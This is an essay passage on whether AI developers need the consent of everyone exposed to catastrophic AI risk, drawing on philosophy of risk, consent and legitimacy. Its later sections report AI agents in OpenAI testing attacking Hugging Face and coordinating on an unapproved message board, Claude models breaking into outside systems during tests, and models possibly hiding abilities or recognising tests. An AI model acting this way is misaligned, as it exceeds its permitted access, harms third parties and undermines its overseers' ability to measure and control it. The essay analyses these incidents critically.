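Häggström applies Hansson's objection to AI through a comparison with geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). He thinks this is perhaps the closest comparison in the literature because geoengineering would also affect virtually everyone. Giving each person a veto would in effect ban projects that affect many people, and technological progress would stop. Without a veto, some people would bear the effects without having consented. Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals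 without the right to opt out".

Häggström still thinks AI companies need permission, because transforming society without clear democratic consent looks to him like an injustice against everyone, even if nobody dies. The election he asks for would leave an outvoted minority, but a democratic decision doesn't have to be unanimous to be better than a decision by a few executives. An election also partly answers Hansson's complaint about finished proposals, since candidates can offer voters different policies.

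Aaronson is less troubled by the lack of permission. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, he replies that they could equally ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. Societies have indeed absorbed enormous upheavals that nobody consented to. But Dario Amodei has said that AI has a 10 to 25% chance of causing a civilization-scale catastrophe, and the makers of the printing press did not believe that about their invention. Aaronson also asks what right anyone would have to take AI away now from the people who use it, and an elected government would have a better answer to that than a single objector with a veto.

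### More power for those with more at stake

The philosopher Jukka Varelius has defended collective informed consent against Hansson's objection. He argues that a veto has some uses even in collective decisions, and that where it is inappropriate, a person's power over the decision should depend on the interest they have at stake. Ownership alone wouldn't justify a veto. He thinks it would be strange if an owner could keep others off land that meant nothing to the owner when those others could survive only by using it. People whose interests are outweighed could receive compensation.

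Varelius's approach avoids the stalemate without treating all objections alike, but like weighted voting, it makes little difference when the risk is extinction. People on the other side may also have their lives at stake, such as someone with a fatal disease whose best hope of a cure is AI. The approach can compare that person's claim with those of people who fear extinction, but it can't give both sides a veto.

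### Prohibiting a risk or paying for it

Few philosophers have defended individual rights as strongly as Robert Nozick, but even he did not want to forbid every act to which the victim hasn't consented. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he points out that it is sometimes impossible to ask, because nobody knows who the victim will be or because finding out would require a very costly survey of the whole population. If the benefits are great, he thinks it may sometimes be permissible to act first and compensate the victims afterwards.

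Nozick limits this in two ways. Some injuries are beyond compensation, so a rule that requires compensation in effect forbids them. Other acts frighten people even when they know they will be paid. Suppose a stranger tells you he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid, and if he never came, you would get nothing for your fear. Nozick thinks this uncompensated fear is a reason to prohibit such acts.

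For an act that only risks violating someone's rights, Nozick lists three possible rules:

- Prohibit it, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
- Permit it if whoever does it compensates the people it actually harms.
- Permit it if whoever does it compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Compensating victims afterwards cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Paying everyone in advance is conceivable, and at $1,000 each it would cost $8.2 trillion. But $1,000 is only a guess, and as Nozick says of such prices, the best way to discover what people would accept is to negotiate with them. Some would accept no sum, which brings back the problem of the veto.

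That leaves prohibition, at least for a risk large enough to frighten people, though Nozick does not say how large that is. He notes that a society may allow mines and trains because they are valuable, while forbidding a compulsory game of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to a passer-by. He admits that saying the benefits must be "great enough" is of little help without "some social mechanism to decide this". So even on his view, a society that recognizes individual rights must still decide collectively which risks are worth taking.

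### Hansson's fair-system test

Hansson argued in 2003 that others may override a person's right not to be exposed to risk if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits that person. He arrived at this test after finding problems with simpler rules.

The simplest rule is to allow any risk whose total benefits outweigh it. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one person to so much danger.

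Requiring instead that every risk bring a greater benefit to the person exposed would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass. The rule has to let people trade risks. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all benefit from being able to drive. The trades can also be less direct. You may live with pollution from a factory whose products you never buy, while other people live with pollution from a factory that makes things you use.

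Even a system that benefits everyone can be unjust. Hansson describes a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work, though even the second class is slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds that each person must receive a fair share of the advantages. Under his final test, a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

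Under this test, a developer would have to justify exposing each person to the risk, but would not need that person's consent. Frontier AI might pass if its benefits reached people everywhere, but at present the exchange of risks and benefits looks lopsided. Drivers impose much the same danger on each other, whereas most people who would die in an AI catastrophe cannot endanger the developers in return and own no part of their companies.

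Extinction raises a further difficulty. Hansson accepts that minimizing expected deaths works well for road safety, because there are so many accidents that chance evens out. If seat belts are expected to reduce deaths from 400 to 300 a year, they probably will. He says nothing can even out a nuclear war in this way. His own test has the same problem, since a system of trading risks can't compensate anyone for a loss that ends the system.

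### What could each person reasonably reject?

Contractualism, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, gives each person something close to a veto. On this view, an action is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). One person's claim to be saved from a fatal illness outweighs any number of other people's headaches, because contractualism does not allow the headaches to be added together. But the rejection must be reasonable, so a person cannot block an action just by saying no.

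Contractualists disagree about how to judge risks. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Rüger values a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. The second vaccine is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, compared with 8 for the first. Frick would choose the second because beforehand it is in every child's interest.

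Judged by the outcome instead, the vaccine that paralyses is better. The other vaccine will almost certainly kill some children, about 1,000 on average, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who can't use a leg. Scanlon used to judge by the outcome but has changed his mind, crediting Frick.

Rüger is not persuaded by Frick's approach and offers a counterexample. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one weak box or at the other 25. Shooting at the weak box will kill the person inside. The other boxes have thicker glass that will deflect the bullets but shatter and disfigure the occupants, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if one is killed and 9.52 if 25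 are disfigured, so Frick's approach favours the killing. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent.

Frick's approach could let an AI project go ahead despite a great many refusals. Suppose a superintelligence would cure every disease but had a 2% chance of killing everyone. If a sick person's life now has a value of 8 and a healthy person's has a value of 10, building it would give each of them an expected value of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. The sick person would gain 1.8 and the healthy person would lose 0.2. The sick person's complaint against stopping the project is nine times as strong as the healthy person's complaint against building it, so the healthy person could not reasonably reject it. Judging by the outcome gives no clear answer, since the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

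These numbers are invented, and they leave out the important question of whether extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths. Many people think it would be, but they can't make that objection within the theory. Contractualists of this kind count only personal reasons, so the end of humanity enters the calculation only as each person's own death.

The approach also assumes that people agree about how to weigh a gamble. Scharding (2020) objects that they don't, so some could reasonably reject any limit it sets, and proposes taking account of the population's average attitude to risk. This is much easier to satisfy than eight billion vetoes, but it exposes unusually cautious people to risks they would have refused. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises the separate objection that Frick's approach can't explain why society owes compensation to people who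 lose the gamble. This would matter for harms that people survive, such as the loss of a livelihood.

### A veto only for catastrophic risks

Perhaps each person could have a veto over catastrophic and irreversible risks, but nothing else. There are precedents for reserving vetoes for important matters. *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* (Bouton, 2015) says that European Union governments generally decide "sensitive" matters unanimously, so any one of them can block a decision. UNDRIP likewise uses its strictest wording for relocation and hazardous waste.

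This would solve most of Hansson's problem, since nobody could veto a neighbour's car or coal stove. But the problem would remain for the AI systems that the veto did cover. If each of the European Union's 27 members had an independent 1% chance of refusing, they would all agree about 76% of the time. With 8.2 billion people and the same odds, somebody would certainly refuse, so the veto would in practice be a prohibition. Prohibition may well be the right response to a serious risk of extinction, but the reason for it would be the danger, which would be just as great if nobody had objected.

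Someone would also have to decide which risks qualify. Almost everything has some chance of causing a catastrophe. Häggström mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. If anyone could declare a risk catastrophic, the veto would cover everything again.

If the developers decided what the veto covered, it might cover nothing. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946 they still called further work on the question "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources autonomously, and that fully understanding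 these risks would take further research. Neither disaster happened, but in both cases the people who wanted to go ahead also decided that the remaining doubt was small enough.

Developers do have more formal ways of grading risk. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023), OpenAI rated each model from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and took the highest of the four ratings as the model's overall risk. A veto could apply to any model above a certain rating. But OpenAI set the thresholds itself, and Häggström warns that a clever enough model could hide its abilities during the tests.

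An independent body would be a better judge, though it would face the same disagreements as everyone else. If the veto applied to risks above 1%, superintelligence would fall below that threshold on the 0.1% estimate that Aaronson attributes to most of his friends, but above it on the estimates of 10% to 95% from the people he calls "doomers". The body would have to choose between such estimates, or decide what to do when it couldn't. Those choices would determine whether anyone had a veto, and requiring everyone's consent to them would bring back the stalemate.

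## Can use, silence or hypothetical agreement count as consent?

Nobody can ask eight billion people individually and expect them all to agree, so defenders of a global project may look for consent in another form. They could argue that people have already agreed through what they do, or would agree if asked properly. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines both ideas as they apply to geoengineering, where nobody could opt out of the effects either.

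Wong compares three models of consent. Explicit consent is consent that people actually give, and it is the most direct way to make a decision their own. But it risks the stalemate that Hansson feared, and it would require the agreement of people not yet born and an understanding of effects that scientists can't predict. Implied consent is inferred from conduct, such as buying a product or accepting a similar risk elsewhere. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has asked them.

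Wong also claims that the model of consent people prefer depends on the political order they favour. The social scientist Steve Rayner had matched explicit consent with direct democracy, implied consent with markets, and hypothetical consent with hierarchies. Someone who thinks a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it have deliberated and assented will want explicit consent, while someone content to leave decisions to elected representatives may think it enough that people would accept the institutions. Critics who call geoengineering undemocratic because people can't decide on it directly are therefore assuming a contested view of democracy.

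This helps explain why some people defend AI companies by citing their sales while others demand a vote. But it doesn't make the three models equally good, since each can fail by its own supporters' standards. For example, even the strongest supporters of markets don't think an agreement between a buyer and a seller can justify poisoning a third person's well.

Wong doesn't choose between the models. Wong describes one approach that fits the model to the technology and to the political beliefs of the people affected. That could work for the Seminole Nation, whose council can vote on a data centre. The people affected by a worldwide project have conflicting political beliefs, and Wong accepts that the approach then needs a further way to settle the conflict.

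### Have a billion users agreed?

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for never asking the public whether it wanted their chatbots. One possible reply is that the companies asked each customer by offering the product, and more than a billion people agreed by using it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026 and Google's Gemini had 950 million in July. These numbers are evidence that people value the products. Someone who uses a chatbot every day presumably gets something out of it, whatever they tell a pollster.

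Consent covers only what people understand themselves to be agreeing to. A person who signs up for a chatbot lets a company provide a service and handle some data. Even the scope of that permission is unclear. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that consent traditionally assumes a specific, foreseeable and reversible use, whereas generative AI can turn one person's data into endless new material. If agreeing to share a voice recording doesn't clearly cover everything a model might do with that voice, using a chatbot can't count as consent to building superintelligence.

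In the United States, many people use AI without approving of it. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of American adults use chatbots. Even if everyone in the 16% who expect AI to benefit society used one, they would make up only about a third of users. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys based on random samples, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

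The United States is unusual, however. A Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries found that most people felt good about AI (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Negative emotions outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. So the argument from use can't be dismissed by saying that users secretly hate AI. It is weak because liking a product, or even AI in general, doesn't give a company permission to risk the user's life.

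Some users know about the risk, and their subscriptions help pay for the next model, so they may be badly placed to complain that the company built it. But a person can pay for a chatbot while hoping that governments will stop the race before it becomes dangerous, just as a driver can buy a car and want stricter speed limits.

Even if every user had knowingly accepted the danger, they could waive only their own claims. A billion users would be about one in eight of the world's population, and the other seven billion people would face the same risk of extinction without having agreed to anything. This group shrinks as AI becomes more popular, but a company doesn't gain the consent of the remaining non-users by signing up other people.

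### When silence means yes

Silence is sometimes consent. If a dinner guest asks whether anyone minds an open window and nobody answers, the guest may open it. Everyone heard the question, anyone could have objected with almost no effort or risk, and an objection would have kept the window shut.

AI developers have not asked the public such a question. In the typical country in the Gallup survey, 81% of people knew that AI tools exist. About a fifth did not, so their silence can't be a response to a proposal about AI.

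Objecting can also be difficult. An employee whose firm expects everyone to use AI may have to use it or fall behind, and a student may face much the same choice. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the theory that people consent to their government by staying in the country. One might as well say, he wrote, that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. People who object to the risks of AI have even less chance of escape, because most of them could give up chatbots but doing so wouldn't protect them from an AI catastrophe.

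### Starr's method of reading consent from accidents

A more ambitious kind of implied consent is inferred from people's behaviour towards other dangers. If the public has long tolerated cars and aeroplanes, perhaps it has shown what it would tolerate from a new technology. The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in 1969. He assumed that society had found acceptable balances between benefits and accidental deaths through "trial, error and subsequent corrective steps".

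Starr estimated the risks and benefits of activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, treating some as voluntary and others as involuntary. Otway and Cohen summarize his main results in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). The acceptable risk seemed to grow with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make people accept about eight times the risk. People also seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

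The second result makes it harder to infer consent to AI from its popularity. If people accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from an activity they choose, Starr's ratio implies that they would accept only about a 1 in 10 million chance from an imposed one with similar benefits. People mostly choose whether to use a chatbot, but they don't choose whether to be exposed to a superintelligence built by someone else.

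Otway and Cohen doubted that Starr's numbers meant much. When they fitted curves to his data, acceptable risk grew with about the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points. One of them was natural hazards, which have no benefit, so he placed it arbitrarily. The two curves also crossed, so no fixed ratio separated voluntary from involuntary risk.

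The estimates of benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while Otway and Cohen's alternative method gave about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks. Starr attached caveats to his results, but Otway and Cohen worried that others were treating those results almost as laws of behaviour.

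Even perfect accident statistics would be poor evidence of consent, because they record deaths, not how dangerous people thought the activity was at the time. Otway and Cohen point out that Americans travelled more by car as cars became safer and as incomes rose. The increase might show that people had judged the risk acceptable, or only that more of them could afford a car.

There are no such statistics to interpret for advanced AI. Wong distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities or could find them out, from uncertainty, where they can't. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone are too far apart to settle on one. The lowest might be compared to ordinary industrial hazards, though none of those threatens everybody at once, and no society has knowingly accepted anything comparable to the highest. Whoever picked the comparison would in effect be consenting on everyone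 else's behalf, which is why Wong thinks this model invites rule by experts.

Starr's assumption about trial and error also fails when the risk is extinction. After a plane crash, engineers can fix the fault and passengers can decide whether to keep flying, but after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Humanity's earlier survival of its technologies therefore could not show that it had struck an acceptable balance.

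### What would people agree to?

When an unconscious patient needs an urgent operation, doctors go ahead because the patient would almost certainly agree. Hypothetical consent is most convincing in cases like this, because the patient can't answer and the doctors have good evidence about what the answer would be. If they know that the patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds, they can no longer assume agreement to a transfusion. Hypothetical consent is less convincing for AI, because most people exposed to it can be asked, and many have already said what they think.

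Political philosophers often use a more idealized version of hypothetical agreement. John Rawls asked what principles rational people would choose under fair conditions. Wong notes that one could instead ask what people would accept given the real world's scarcity and inequalities of power. Neither approach requires getting actual consent from everyone affected.

Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone because it isn't an agreement. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, proof that you would have accepted a 2% risk of extinction in return for a cure would not give a developer your consent.

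The usual reply is that hypothetical agreement is meant to show whether a policy can be justified to each person, so it doesn't need to bind people as a promise does. Wong cites a 2000 paper by Cynthia Stark that defends this role. If a well-informed person concerned about their own life would refuse a gamble, a large total benefit to others doesn't answer that person's complaint. Scanlon's contractualism relies on a similar idea.

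Used this way, hypothetical consent is a reasonable test, but its result depends heavily on who does the imagining. Score death at 0, a person's life as it is now at *V*, and life after a successful superintelligence at *B*. An agent who maximizes expected value will accept a probability *p* of extinction if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *V*, which means *p* < 1 − *V*/*B*.

If AI would raise a life from 8 to 10, this agent accepts any risk below 20%, which is within Amodei's range for a catastrophe. If AI would only raise it from 9.8 to 10, the limit is 2%. An agent who cares more about losses than gains would set a lower limit in both cases. Changing these assumptions can therefore produce hypothetical consent to almost any level of risk.

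Better facts would reduce disagreement, but people also disagree about what makes a life good. Wong argues that geoengineering could change the conditions of human flourishing, and even what it means to be human, so a decision about it would draw on people's whole religious and moral outlooks. Superintelligence could change these things at least as much. One person may look forward to a life without work or disease while another thinks such a life would be empty. Both may be rational, and there are no neutral conditions under which they would obviously agree.

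Wong also worries that hypothetical consent may be redundant. If a policy is justified because the imagined procedure is fair, or because the policy serves everyone's interests, one can give those reasons directly. Suppose the bridge in Häggström's taxi example is collapsing and jumping is the only way to survive. The passengers would agree to jump, but their imagined agreement adds very little to the driver's justification, which is that jumping would save their lives.

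Asking what each person would accept isn't entirely redundant. It helps guard against adding up benefits and forgetting who bears the risk. The answer also depends partly on each person's own values, as with the patient who refuses transfusions. But the word "consent" is misleading here, because actual consent gives someone a permission they didn't have before. A developer with a strong hypothetical argument should say that the project is justified and defend that claim against people who actually object.

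### Replacing consent with legitimate institutions

Another response is to ask who may decide, rather than look for substitutes for individual consent. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer propose this in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management* for large experiments that would reflect sunlight away from the Earth. Their earlier ethical principles, modelled on those for medical research, required securing the global public's consent "in some appropriate form". By 2013 they thought the medical analogy had an important limit, because nobody can take part in a climate experiment unless everybody does.

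Morrow and colleagues compare such experiments to putting fluoride in drinking water or running a national pension scheme. Governments do these things without unanimous agreement, and few people think this alone makes them wrong. Morrow and colleagues quote the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who says politics is concerned with "how to get along when consent is lacking". They argue that legitimacy plays the role in collective decisions that consent plays in individual ones.

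This would be an empty reassurance if any government or committee counted as legitimate. Morrow and colleagues therefore adopt a standard that Buchanan developed with the political scientist Robert Keohane for global institutions. It has three parts:

- Democratic states must give the institution their continuing consent. Morrow and colleagues would also want the consent of at least the larger and "less illegitimate" undemocratic states, because so many people live in them.
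- The institution must not persist in violating human rights. It must keep to its stated mission and methods, and do more good than the feasible alternatives.
- It must be transparent and accountable, so that outsiders can understand what it does, challenge it and impose sanctions on it.

Even if the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to hand the decision to benevolent experts, the arrangement would be illegitimate if the public could not monitor and sanction them. In *Toward Legitimate Governance of Solar Geoengineering Research*, which started from two proposed experiments in the United States, Jinnah, Nicholson and Flegal (2019) similarly conclude that public engagement is necessary but not sufficient for legitimate governance.

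This proposal still requires the consent of states, and Wong thinks it also relies on individuals' hypothetical or implied consent, or perhaps on their having delegated the decision. Grounding the institution's authority in fair procedures and respect for rights can avoid this reliance. The institution could then bind people who had refused, without anyone having to claim that they had agreed.

For AI, this approach seems more promising than counting users or imagining rational agents, because it gives people some actual control over the decision. But Morrow and colleagues limit their claim to experiments. They say deploying the technology would be a more serious and longer-term commitment and may require stricter conditions. Building superintelligence is closer to deployment, since a developer who lost control of it might be unable to stop it.

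A legitimate institution can also make an illegitimate decision. Morrow and colleagues give the example of a government that follows every correct procedure but strips an ethnic minority of its basic rights. If exposing people to a substantial risk of extinction violates their right to life, a global institution might lack the authority to permit superintelligence at the level of risk Amodei describes, even if it had the authority to forbid it or to permit it once it was safe enough.

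## Could consent to advanced AI be free, prior and informed?

If a legitimate institution asked states, peoples or voters to permit the next generation of AI, their agreement would mean little unless they understood the risk, were asked in time and could say no. These are the conditions that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) sets for Indigenous peoples. Frontier developers in late 2026 meet none of these conditions for the world at large, but governments and developers could remove many of the obstacles.

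### What developers know about the risk

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as low. A misaligned model acts on goals its developers did not intend. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed this rating in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect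 a higher risk. The review is fairly reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about their successors, because Anthropic is working to make those more capable.

Evaluators also struggle to measure what a model can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on extra information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation that will arise after a model's release, and that since at least GPT-4 in 2023, people have kept finding new abilities in models for many months after release.

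Measuring what a model would *try* to do is even harder. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic lists similar limitations in its report, including that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

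### Agreeing to an unknown risk

People can give informed consent without knowing the odds of harm. Neither the researchers nor the first volunteers to take a new drug know how it will affect humans. The volunteers' consent can still be valid if the researchers explain that no human has taken the drug before, what it did to animals, and how bad the worst outcome could be.

A developer could describe advanced AI in the same way. It could tell people that estimates of the chance of extinction run from a fraction of a percent to more than half, that there is no accepted method for choosing between them, and that the developer cannot list everything the model can do. An adult with no technical training could understand this and answer yes or no. Calling the risk "low" would not be enough, because people would not know whether that meant one in a hundred or one in a million.

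However, volunteers in a drug trial are given protections as well as a description of the risks. Researchers start by giving a small dose to a few people and stop if someone falls ill, and volunteers can leave at any time. Even if everything goes wrong, the drug harms only people who agreed to take it. Developers can also start small, by releasing a model to a few users, but this doesn't confine a loss of control to those users. Consent is therefore difficult mainly because nobody can put a limit on what people would be agreeing to, and less because people don't know the odds.

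Consent to uncertainty also covers only the uncertainty that a developer can't reasonably reduce. If the oil company CGC had honestly told the Sarayaku that the effects of exploration were unknown, their agreement would still have been a poor excuse for not studying those effects. Consent is an equally poor excuse for an AI developer to skip a useful safety test.

Better research can reduce the uncertainty about AI, and an honest description can cover much of what remains. But consent has some limit in principle, because nobody can consent to an effect that no one can describe, except in the weak sense of agreeing to accept unknown effects.

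### When the evidence is secret

The public often knows less than the developer. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had carefully read everything Anthropic published would have had too favourable a view of the safeguards.

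Something similar happened when Anthropic reported how much AI was speeding up its own research. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was arguably accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

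That review was part of a larger study, for which Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could accelerate other AI developers.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted text of METR's report on Anthropic. Anthropic refused on 4 December, accepting that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and calling this a trade-off (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy within a week (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report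 on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

Some of what developers know is too dangerous to publish, such as how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But people deciding whether to accept a risk don't need those details, just as a patient doesn't need to know how to synthesize a drug. They need to know how bad the outcome could be, how strong the evidence is, which safeguards have failed, and what the developer is withholding and why.

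Anthropic's redactions are a harder case because they removed the evidence itself. If faster AI progress is part of the danger, publishing a method that speeds up progress could make everyone less safe. But the method is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and an outsider who can't see it can't tell whether the company hid it for safety or for commercial reasons.

The usual solution is for someone trustworthy to read the secret material and report on it. METR had a right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers could at least learn whether they were missing something important. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, although it removed nothing. Under FPIC, technical advisers should be independent of the developer. A parliament with a legal right to read such evidence in confidence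 would come closer to that standard.

Secrecy is therefore an obstacle that legislators could mostly remove. The public would still have to take some of the evidence on trust, but so do patients who rely on a doctor's reading of clinical trials. Secrecy may do more harm later. Cotra argues that nobody can develop proper safety standards while the evidence about risk stays hidden, and without standards the public would be no better informed the next time it was asked to consent.

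### Asking before the risk begins

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days. People had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved. The larger figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

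Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The organizations affected by four incidents at Anthropic had not agreed to take part in its tests either. In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

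Cotra notes that after the recent incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning (the part of training in which a model learns from rewards) to improve safety. This suggests that the danger can begin while a model is still in training.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and better containment may prevent many repeats. But they all happened during testing, so a rule requiring consent only at public release would not have helped Hugging Face.

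Such a rule would never apply to some models. Anthropic's risk report covers an internal system called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. A model like that can still help build its successor. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

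Governments do look at models before the public gets them. In Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026), a written question and answer in the British Parliament, the government says that its AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment. By then, though, the developer has trained the model, and the developer's staff may have been using it for some time.

Asking for consent before training would meet the "prior" requirement, but at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Anthropic itself warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Seeking consent for a dam involves the same conflict between "prior" and "informed", but engineers can at least predict roughly how much land it will flood.

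The safeguards can also turn out to differ from their description. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, these filters did not run on 133 million chats with the company's contractors. Anyone who had consented to those models in 2025 because of the filters would have consented to something other than what happened. A single early consent could not have taken account of this, or of the higher risk rating in August.

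A law requiring permission before large training runs and again before internal use would remove most of this obstacle for future models. It is too late to ask the world before existing models are built or before the race begins. Developers have also made large commitments assuming they will go ahead. Calvin's list of complaints includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion in computing power, which Amodei calls ordinary business. CGC likewise had a contract and a schedule when it first came to Sarayaku. Still, a people who weren't asked about a mine can decide whether the company may extend it.

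### Is anyone free to refuse?

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry. He lists several choices that he says cost Anthropic a lot of money, including strong protections against biological weapons. But Calvin points out that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. If it did stop, others might overtake it.

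Voters who heard this argument might agree to let a careful company continue because they feared a careless one. Having only bad options doesn't by itself make consent unfree. A cancer patient can freely agree to dangerous surgery, since the surgeon didn't cause the cancer. But each AI developer is one of the rivals that the others warn about. If people agree to let Anthropic and OpenAI continue, each out of fear of the other, their consent looks much more like agreement under threat, even though neither company has threatened anybody.

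Competition between states has the same effect, because a government may approve a dangerous project at home so that another country doesn't build the system first. An agreement under which a refusal also stopped the rivals would let people choose whether anyone builds the system, rather than who builds it. The British MP David Reed asked ministers about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. Such a power could relieve American voters of the pressure from competition between American companies, but not from competition with other countries. An agreement that also bound other countries would be politically hard to reach, but it is possible in principle.

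Dependence on AI at work is easier to deal with. FPIC bars officials from threatening the services a people already has. Similarly, a vote on more powerful systems need not put at risk the ones people already use. An accountant who relies on a chatbot could keep it and still vote against superintelligence. This protection will probably weaken as people hand more work over to AI, because they may increasingly need each new version to keep things running.

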